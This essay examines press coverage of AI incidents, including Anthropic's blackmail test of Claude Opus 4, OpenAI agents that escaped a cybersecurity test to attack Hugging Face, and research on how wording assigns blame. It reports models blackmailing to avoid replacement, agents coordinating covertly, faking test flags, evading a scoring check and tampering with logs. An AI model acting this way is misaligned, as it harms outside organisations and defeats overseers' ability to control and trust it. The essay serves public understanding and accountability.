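A contrived test can still reveal a disposition, just as a crash test shows how a car behaves in a crash without measuring how often crashes happen. In its first report, Fortune called the blackmail scenario "highly contrived" but thought it showed that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning when it had goals related to survival and no ethical option.

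The analogy with the actor also has a weakness, because an actor's threats are confined to the play. An AI agent with access to a company's email may send a threat even if it is "only" playing a part, and whether the model meant it makes no difference to the person who receives it. The Next Web makes much the same reply to people who say that Claude was just role-playing an evil AI.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that a single striking case can be a useful warning, but they want to know whether the behaviour recurs. The high rates in five developers' models are only partial evidence that it does, because all the models faced much the same story, and something in that story could have produced the behaviour in each of them. Varying the story a great deal would be a better check than adding more models.

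Anthropic's researchers may have chosen a blackmail scenario because it was vivid. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". This shows that the researchers wanted the test to make an impression, which will look damning to anyone who suspects companies of exaggerating. It doesn't show that they misreported what the model did, and they published the conditions that critics now use against them. Still, researchers who choose a scenario for its vividness should expect headlines to focus on the vivid part.

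In 2026 it became harder to argue that AI systems take harmful unauthorised actions only in staged scenes. Anthropic cites an agent called MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used software library. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Neither case involved a model facing replacement, so they don't confirm the 84 percent blackmail figure or show how common blackmail would be. They also don't refute Summerfield and colleagues, who never claimed that such behaviour was impossible. They do weaken the position of people who dismissed every worrying test because it was staged.

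### What a reader needs to know

The first questions are whether anyone ran a test and, if so, who. Checking that would have been enough to stop the drone story. Anthropic ran the blackmail test, and it both sells the model and campaigns on AI safety, so an independent repetition would be more useful than further comment on Anthropic's report.

Readers also need to know what the testers told the model and what choices they gave it. A bad result is less surprising if the testers told the model to pursue a goal no matter what, or gave it only one alternative to behaving badly.

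A rate such as "96 percent" means little unless readers know what was counted, which could be runs of one scenario, different scenarios, models, or conversations with real customers. A claim that a model "can" or "has been known to" do something, with no rate given, may be based on a single transcript.

Reporters leave out the comparison most easily. A useful comparison might be with an older model, a competitor's model, or the same model with one detail of the test scenario changed. A claim about everyday risk needs a comparison that includes ordinary use, where Anthropic said it had seen no sign of this tendency.

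All of this fits into a short news item:

Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Opus 4, in a fictional office. Testers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, planted emails about its replacement and an engineer's affair, and left it to choose between blackmailing the engineer and accepting its replacement. It threatened the engineer in 84 percent of runs, more often than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic says it has not seen this tendency in ordinary use.

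The headline could be "AI model wrote blackmail threats in test with only one alternative".

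## How was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reported?

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test, although no tester had asked them to. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and how they behave.

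The two accounts agree on most of the facts. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. But about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on what METR calls an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code.

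Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. It knew by then that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose system it was. According to OpenAI, it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's report also describes earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack.

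### What were the agents after?

The first reports said that the agents broke in to steal hidden answers to the test. Stokel-Walker (2026) gave this explanation in the Scientific American article *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, and Fortune (2026) gave the same one a week later. OpenAI agreed in its August report, writing that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

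METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into the target. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to read their logs and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They were looking for a way past this check in records of other test runs stored on Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents could have just handed in their flags.

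The July reports described roughly the equivalent of a student stealing the answer sheet, while METR's finding was closer to a student who already has the answers and wants to know how examiners catch cheats, which involves more deception. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own logs, though wherever METR found them reasoning about it, they were trying to fool the scoring program, not a person. By October, the press was also reporting this newer motive. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune, said the agents attacked to try to hide that they had cheated. That is closer to METR's finding than the July reports were, but most readers would probably assume that the agents were hiding from people.

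METR also contradicts a Fortune subheading that said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". While working, agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the others on the board.

METR describes the limits of its own account at length. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and let OpenAI remove confidential details. Because the logs were so long, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do much of the reading. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was.

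The terms of the investigation also limited what reporters could learn from it. METR could examine what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had responded. The best independent evidence is therefore about the models. Reporters had to rely on OpenAI's own report and its employees for information about the company's part in the attack.

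### Agents that escaped

Early coverage focused on the agents' behaviour. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) described an agent that escaped containment, and quoted security executive Katie Moussouris comparing today's models to "the world's cleverest octopus escape artists". A month later, the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* said the agents had formed a "swarm" and done whatever it took to achieve their goal.

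Experts disagreed about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than the model having malicious goals of its own.

Hobbhahn has the stronger argument. According to METR, the instructions clearly limited agents to one specified flaw, and the agents discussed this limit at length while looking for ways around it. But Woodward was right that "rogue" suggests malice, and nobody involved claimed to have found any. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

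The July stories were dramatic but understated what had happened. They mostly described a single agent, because OpenAI had not yet said that hundreds took part. METR later found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Some agents had also run experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because another agent asked them to. This is hard to reconcile with the reassuring account that each agent was just trying to finish its task. Training could explain the behaviour without any feelings of loyalty, since one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

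This version of the story most often leaves out the conditions of the test. Readers learned that OpenAI had loosened its safeguards, but not that many of the tasks were impossible or that staff had seen similar behaviour in June. Reporters could not have known either of these last two facts in July, but they could by late August. Both make the agents' conduct much easier to understand.

### A company that lost control of its test

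Other coverage focused on why OpenAI's test could reach the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported at the end of July that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable. The August report gave this account firmer support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the alerts that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

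The most damaging article was a New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees had emailed executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes all such concerns seriously and has channels for reporting them.

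This evidence connects a release date to a decision about safety, a link that the recklessness charge usually lacks, but it has two weaknesses. The headline says OpenAI "ignored" the employees, but the executives answered the warning and overruled it, much as OpenAI had overruled its testers before the GPT-4o update. And if the model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, pressure to release models on time can't fully explain why that model's test went wrong. It could still explain why monitoring was limited across the company.

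Training also links the company to the behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to these models. In one case, an agent copied a hidden reference answer and the training program rewarded it. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that the July test gave the same failing mark to an agent that admitted failure and one that was caught cheating, so an agent with an impossible task lost nothing by cheating.

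OpenAI accepts much of this but calls the attack an "outlier scenario". It adds that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test without those controls.

Some insiders thought the problem extended beyond one test. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay blaming the company's culture. Moskovsky Komsomolets, citing the Guardian, reported that he called such incidents typical of an industry working at this speed and said AI laboratories should run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of backup for human error.

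His point about the industry matters because coverage of OpenAI's failings can suggest that a better-run company would have avoided such trouble. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported this under the headline *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times investigation, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked outside systems.

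OpenAI still had the worst record. The same summary says its systems accounted for more than ten incidents, including attempts to get into American government websites. Financiarul mentions over 100 incidents involving agents from leading laboratories, and Moskovsky Komsomolets says that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations. These figures count different things, so the larger ones don't show that attacks increased.

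### A company that dramatised its product

Some critics thought that OpenAI's announcement was the real story. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "primarily a public-relations story" in an interview for Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, and said it was part of a campaign that began with GPT-2 in 2019. He makes the familiar argument that companies advertise how powerful their models are when they warn that the models are dangerous. The article adds that Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack drew little attention until OpenAI's announcement five days later.

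OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told Geo News that technology available outside the leading laboratories could already carry out such breaches, and that his own firm had seen similar results without the latest models. His comments, and those of the researchers who called the attack old-school, are fair evidence that "state-of-the-art" was an overstatement, at least for the hacking itself. The coordination of hundreds of agents was more likely to be new, but OpenAI had not announced it yet.

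The rest of the charge is weaker. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and reported it to the police, so OpenAI did not start the story. The claim that nobody cared is also wrong, since Geo News says the first disclosure had rattled the cybersecurity community. OpenAI could still have tried to make the best of bad news, as Thickstun suspects, but it later published a report that admits to missed warnings, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

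*The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, a September column in The Indian Express by an assistant professor at IIT Bombay, argues that words such as "agents", "message board" and "messages" present code as humanlike beings with minds. It says this exaggerates the code's abilities and hides the economic harm that the industry does. Yet the column's own summary says that the agents "escaped their sandbox" and "communicated and coordinated". The writer probably found, as reporters did, that the events are hard to describe in any other way.

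"Message board" is a reasonable name for a place where programs left more than 70,000 messages and files for one another, and it doesn't imply that the programs have minds. The objection is stronger against some of METR's other wording, such as its statement that agents "expressed great excitement" on discovering the board. METR's evidence was text containing the words "OH MY GOD!", which a reporter can quote without attributing excitement to the agents.

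The column makes a factual mistake when it says that the picture of agents as autonomous and capable is simply untrue. About 700 agents had just broken into a company that nobody had told them to attack, which makes them autonomous in the engineers' sense of the word.

### A failure of regulation

Politicians gave this account from the start. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying that AI was developing "with no real regulations to keep us safe". He asked for independent testing and disclosure of incidents to be compulsory. The same week, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

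In September, senators began questioning OpenAI's decisions. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 10 September that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. He sent 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called it reckless that OpenAI had kept testing after detecting the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Kapko (2026) noted in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that he also cited recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen his case. Democrats also pressed the company, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

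By the end of the month Hawley had dropped the existential argument. On 30 September he chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title resembled July's headlines, but he spent the hearing talking about companies. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quoted him as saying of the agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product." He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted to make companies pay for damage by agents they had designed recklessly, and to make users liable for deploying agents recklessly. He rejected proposals that he said would let the companies help write their own rules, and complained of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us".

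Hawley's position is compatible with both framings. The company can owe Hugging Face money even if the agents acted on their own. Courts would still have to decide when a design is reckless, which depends on technical information that the developer holds.

Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, used a Senate hearing to urge companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. METR had earlier proposed independent investigations of such incidents, which would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge that companies had signed at the White House the day before,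 because a company could decide to stop being morally bound.

Also on 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported separately that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

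Reports that framed the attack as a failure of regulation correctly said that no outside body had checked OpenAI's test beforehand. It is less clear which missing rule would have helped. A duty to report attacks promptly would have changed little in July, because OpenAI went public a day after it discovered its link to the attack. A duty to report close calls might have done more, since OpenAI would have had to report the administrator-level break-in that it discovered on 5 July before it restarted the tests.

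### How the headlines changed

The table below lists ten headlines by date. The subject counts as "both" when a company only speaks and a model acts. The headlines show the range of coverage but are not a representative sample. The remedy column especially involves some judgement, because few headlines state a remedy.

| Outlet and date | Headline | Subject | Cause named | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
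| Axios, 21 July | "OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models" | Both | A model | None |
| SiliconANGLE, 21 July | "OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing and hacked Hugging Face" | Both | Models that broke out | None |
| Geo News, 22 July | "OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach" | Model | Models that went rogue | None |
| The Media Line, July | "OpenAI Goes Rogue in 'Unprecedented' Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing" | Company | The company's own conduct | None |
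| Anadolu, July | "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" | Both | Models under test | None |
| Axios, 26 August | "OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach" | Company | Warnings that it missed | Act on early alerts |
| TechRadar, 27 August (second half) | "AI agents organized into a 'swarm', considered the risks of attack ..." | Both | Determined, organised agents | None |
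| The Indian Express, September | "The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick. And it's all about the money" | Neither | Profit | Distrust the warnings |
| The Straits Times, 30 September | "OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security" | Company | Executives who ignored staff | Listen to staff, spend more on security |
| Krishnan, 1 October | "Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident" | Neither | "Rogue AI" | Liability and disclosure |

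The grammatical subject of a headline doesn't always show whom the article blames. The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in ‘Unprecedented’ Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing* names the company as the culprit, but the article tells the usual story of an agent that escaped, so the writer was probably using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its model. In another common pattern, the company appears as the source of the news about its own model, as in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026).

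In these examples, the coverage puts more emphasis on the company as a cause from late August on. The simplest explanation is that the evidence changed. In July, reporters had an announcement about what a model had done. By October, they had the missed alerts, the employees' emails and a senator's questions, and OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model. If the emails had leaked in July and the agents' logs had come out in September, the headlines might well have shifted from the company to the model instead.

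By November, a news story could be entirely about the company. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* begins with a recording device that federal agents say an OpenAI engineer hid in an executive conference room. It then describes years of complaints from staff who thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The danger in this article is that a foreign government might steal OpenAI's technology, and the suspect is a man rather than an AI model.

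## Does describing a model as an agent take blame off its maker?

In headlines about the attack on Hugging Face, the subject was sometimes OpenAI and sometimes its agents. Critics of anthropomorphic language think this choice affects whom readers blame. If a newspaper writes "the AI lied" instead of "the company released a system that produces false statements", the sentence no longer mentions the company. Readers may then blame the software, which can't pay damages.

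In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned that people who treat a chatbot as humanlike might shift responsibility from its developers onto the chatbot. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had described a different mistake, which she calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. In both accounts the company that built the system avoids some of the blame, but in Elish's account an innocent person may be blamed instead.

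This worry is harder to test than it looks because a reader can blame the AI more without blaming the company any less. Evidence that people blame AI systems is therefore not enough to show that companies benefit.

### An apology that nobody at xAI wrote

Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported that governments around the world had objected to a surge of sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. On 1 January 2026, Grok's account on the social network X posted, "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". The post described an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing, called it "a failure in safeguards", and said that xAI was reviewing the matter.

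Many outlets reported that Grok had apologised. IBTimes UK published *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'*, and the essay *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects other examples. Newsweek wrote in a headline that Grok "Apologizes", Reuters wrote "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images", and CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem.

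Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explained that a user had asked Grok for the statement and that xAI had not posted it. Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, pointed to another post from the same account, which dismissed the images as "just pixels" and told critics to "log off". According to Orland, one user had asked for a "heartfelt apology note" and another for a "defiant non-apology". Grok wrote both, so neither is evidence of what anyone at xAI thought.

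Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) calls it a lie to report that a language model "admits" anything, but a reporter can make this mistake honestly. Even Ars Technica's article, which explained where the apology came from, opened by saying that Grok had "admitted" generating the images. The mistake still mattered, because the reports passed on a promise that the problem was being "urgently" fixed, which xAI had not made. When journalists asked the company for comment, its automatic reply was "Legacy Media Lies". A reader could believe the promise without believing that Grok has feelings.

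By the middle of January, reporters had a statement from xAI itself. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "we have implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Because xAI uses "we" to describe its own actions, reporters can hold the company to the statement.

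The episode doesn't show that readers blamed Grok instead of xAI. IBTimes UK's own article has a section headed "Developers to Blame, Not Grok", about users who immediately replied that an AI can't regret anything. But people who write angry replies aren't typical readers, so experiments are better evidence of how readers assign blame.

### The same articles with different verbs

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of wording alone. They took three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, and wrote two versions of each. One version used humanlike verbs or presented the system as acting on its own, and the other described mechanisms or people using the system as a tool. For example, one version said that nobody fully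 understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers recruited Americans without a computer science background through the survey site Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each participant answered a set of questions, read seven or eight pages, and then answered a second set. To measure blame, the researchers described harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible. To measure fear of losing control, they asked how strongly participants agreed, for example, that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

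Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, the hypotheses are that the wording makes no difference and that it makes a difference of some plausible size. A factor of 5 in favour of no difference means that the observed answers were five times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. A factor near 1 means that they were about equally likely under both. Bayes factors suit a study that seems to have found little effect, because an ordinary significance test can't distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

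When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes. These included all three rankings of responsibility and the fear of losing control. The remaining outcome, about whether AI will become as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. The raw averages for loss of control look much the same. Agreement fell by about 0.52 points among people who read the humanlike versions and by 0.55 among those who read the plain ones, on a scale with five options. (It fell in every group because the second survey used different statements, so only the comparison between groups means anything.)

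The results were less clear for language models alone. The evidence still favoured no effect on how people ranked the developer, but it was inconclusive for the ranking of the AI and for loss of control. The clearer result therefore depends partly on articles about shopping and film recommendations, which probably frighten few people.

A separate group of 97 people read explicit warnings: a paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on the tests in which AI models wrote blackmail threats. Afterwards they were much more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37. That second factor overstates the evidence, because the questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading,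 whereas the question about society was the same both times.

Even the warnings did not change how much this group blamed developers. The evidence favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers, and was inconclusive on loss of control. So people can read that Claude threatened an executive, become gloomier about AI, and still divide the blame for a chatbot's mistake much as they did before.

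In Hou and colleagues' main experiment, people read neutral explainers in which nobody came to harm, and the survey asked them about unrelated harms. The experiment shows that a few pages describing AI in humanlike terms have little effect on later judgements about other cases. It doesn't show how wording such as "the AI lied" in a report on an accident affects blame for that accident.

### The same accident with a different subject

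Grammar can affect how much people blame a person. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people read about a dinner-table fire. Some read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited as she reached for a napkin. The first group blamed her more and thought she owed more money.

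Petersen and Almor tried something similar with an invented medical chatbot called Dr. A.I., made by a company called Health A.I. In both versions of their story, the chatbot recommended a dangerous home cure, several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, they wrote that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. They began the other with the company creating the chatbot, and wrote that the chatbot had generated a recommendation. They analysed responses from 122 students, leaving out people who hadn't finished or couldn't recall the story. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

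| Average rating | Chatbot described as an agent | Chatbot described as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

These averages hardly differ, and blame for the company was slightly higher, not lower, when the text presented the AI as an agent. Petersen and Almor argue that the averages are misleading because many students gave answers of exactly 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model that accounts for this and for each student's experience with AI. They conclude that when the text presented the AI as an agent, students with little experience blamed the AI more, and students in general blamed the company less.

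The finding about the AI is plausible, since people who know little about a system have more reason to rely on the description they are given. The finding about the company is weaker support for the idea that agent wording protects companies. The study had 122 students, and its averages point the other way. Petersen and Almor also describe the effects of wording on the AI and on the company as opposites, but the statistical model's estimates for the two have the same sign.

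The ratings are also useful because they did not have to add up to 100. The students placed a good deal of blame on the company, the AI and even the patients, but they blamed the company much more than the others in both versions.

Older evidence suggests that wording affects credit as well as blame. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein and colleagues (2020) asked people to divide responsibility and money among those involved in making a picture with AI. In one scenario the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in another it broke copyright law and led to a fine. People gave the AI more responsibility when the text called it an agent rather than a tool.

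This result and the null result of Hou and colleagues are compatible. Epstein and colleagues changed the description of the event that people then judged. They also ran their study before ChatGPT existed, whereas 89 percent of the participants in the 2026 study had used a chatbot. If experience weakens the effect of wording, as Petersen and Almor suggest, the effect may have shrunk since 2020, but nobody has repeated the art study to check.

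### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the blame people place on an AI when the AI can't be held legally responsible. They did not vary any wording.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors, and each judged two of four invented cases. In one, scammers cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping. In the others, someone followed an AI's weight-loss plan, an author's manuscript leaked, and an AI system deleted business data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. They were then told that the AI could bear no fault and asked to divide the fault again among the other three.

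Of the 190 participants whose answers on both cases passed a check, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They gave it some fault in 25 percent of individual judgements. Jurors blamed the AI most often over the leaked manuscript and the deleted data, in 40 and 37 percent of judgements, and least often over the weight-loss plan, in under 10 percent.

The data-loss case resembles the invented example of an accountancy firm whose agent deleted client files. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave no separate blame to the company that deployed it. Critics of anthropomorphic language fear this result. Another juror, who judged the weight-loss case, reasoned the opposite way: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

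Three jurors at first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, which makes it easy to compare what they did next.

| Share of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror 167, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror 99, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror 33, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

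Juror 167 moved all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer. Juror 99 split them among the other three parties in proportion to the points each already had, which raised the victim's share from 10 to about 12. Juror 33 added 15 points to the victim and 10 to the user, and took 10 from the deployer.

Suppose the damage is $100,000, the victim's compensation is reduced by their own share of the fault, and everyone else pays only their own share. With juror 167's numbers, the victim can recover $90,000, including $55,000 from the deployer. With juror 33's, the victim can recover $75,000, including $30,000 from the deployer.

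Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage" and count it in two ways. If the deployer should take all of the AI's fault, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgements, or 73 percent. That count includes juror 99, who scaled up the other three shares in proportion. If proportional sharing doesn't count as leakage, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27 percent. The lower figure is the better measure of whether victims and users suffered from the AI's removal, because the higher one depends on the view that the deployer should take everything, which Nguyen and colleagues don't fully commit to.

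Both figures may include some ordinary inconsistency. People often give slightly different numbers when asked the same question twice, and no group in this experiment repeated the task with the AI still on the list. Jurors also had to make the shares total 100 percent, as American juries often must, while newspaper readers don't have to divide blame this way.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked jurors how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, or feel pain and pleasure. The answers hardly predicted how much jurors blamed the AI, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero. Many jurors who blamed the AI therefore may not have thought of it as a person. Some may have used "the AI" as a name for whatever went wrong.

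### Does blaming the AI spare the company?

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found some evidence that describing a model as an agent takes blame off its maker. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about cases based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, they gave the AI 8 percent of the responsibility, the programmer 40 percent, the company 35 percent and the government 17 percent. But people who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of mind gave it about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility, and gave the company about 3 points less.

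Here too the shares had to total 100 percent, so anyone who gave the AI more had to give someone else less. The study also measured how people already saw the AI, so it can't show that changing the description would change the blame. In a later study, Joo gave the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film, and let people rate each party separately. According to the article's summary, seeing a mind in the AI increases blame of the AI. The research also explored whether it reduces blame of the company, but the summary doesn't give a result.

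An earlier study, which Nguyen and colleagues summarise, suggests that people can blame an AI without letting its owner off. Participants read descriptions based on publicised AI failures, some with a moral violation and some without. When there was a violation, they thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not judge the organisation, the programmers or the users more harshly. A defender of the companies could say that the AI took no blame away from the organisation, while a critic could argue that the organisation should have received more blame for the worse case. The result therefore counts against a simple transfer of blame, but does not prove that the company was fully held to account.

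People also seem willing to judge machines by moral standards. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about "Jarvis", who was either an employee, a company or a robot, and who used a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Participants rated the action about equally wrong in each case, and cared far more about whether Jarvis knew of the danger. But when the pollution did harm someone, people blamed the robot less than the others, according to a summary of the study in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025). Stuart and Kneer's explanation is that people who see real harm look for a human to hold responsible. If so, describing a model as an agent may take less blame off companies after serious incidents than after trivial ones.

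Manoli and colleagues found in experiments that blame can also spread from one AI system to others. People who read about an AI assistant that deliberately sabotaged its colleagues' work thought worse of AI systems in general, but reading about a human assistant who did the same did not make people think worse of humans in general. The experiments did not measure blame of the maker, but the results suggest that when people blame "AI" for something one company's product did, its competitors' reputations may suffer too.

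People seem to have no settled rule for assigning blame when they are judging something other than an invented accident. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people manipulative chatbot replies. Some held the company and its developers responsible, while others held the model or the user responsible. People often described the responsibility as shared or unclear.

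### The company has to be in the story

These experiments suggest that changing a verb has little effect in one sitting, and that giving people the option to blame the AI has more. About a third of the mock jurors blamed the AI when the form allowed it, without being prompted by humanlike language. Humanlike language barely changed the rankings that Hou and colleagues collected, possibly because both groups in that experiment had the AI on their list of possible culprits.

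This is an inference, because nobody has directly compared the two influences. A direct comparison would need one group of jurors who never see the AI on the list. If they gave the deployer the same share of blame as the other jurors did, the AI's presence on the list would matter less than it seems.

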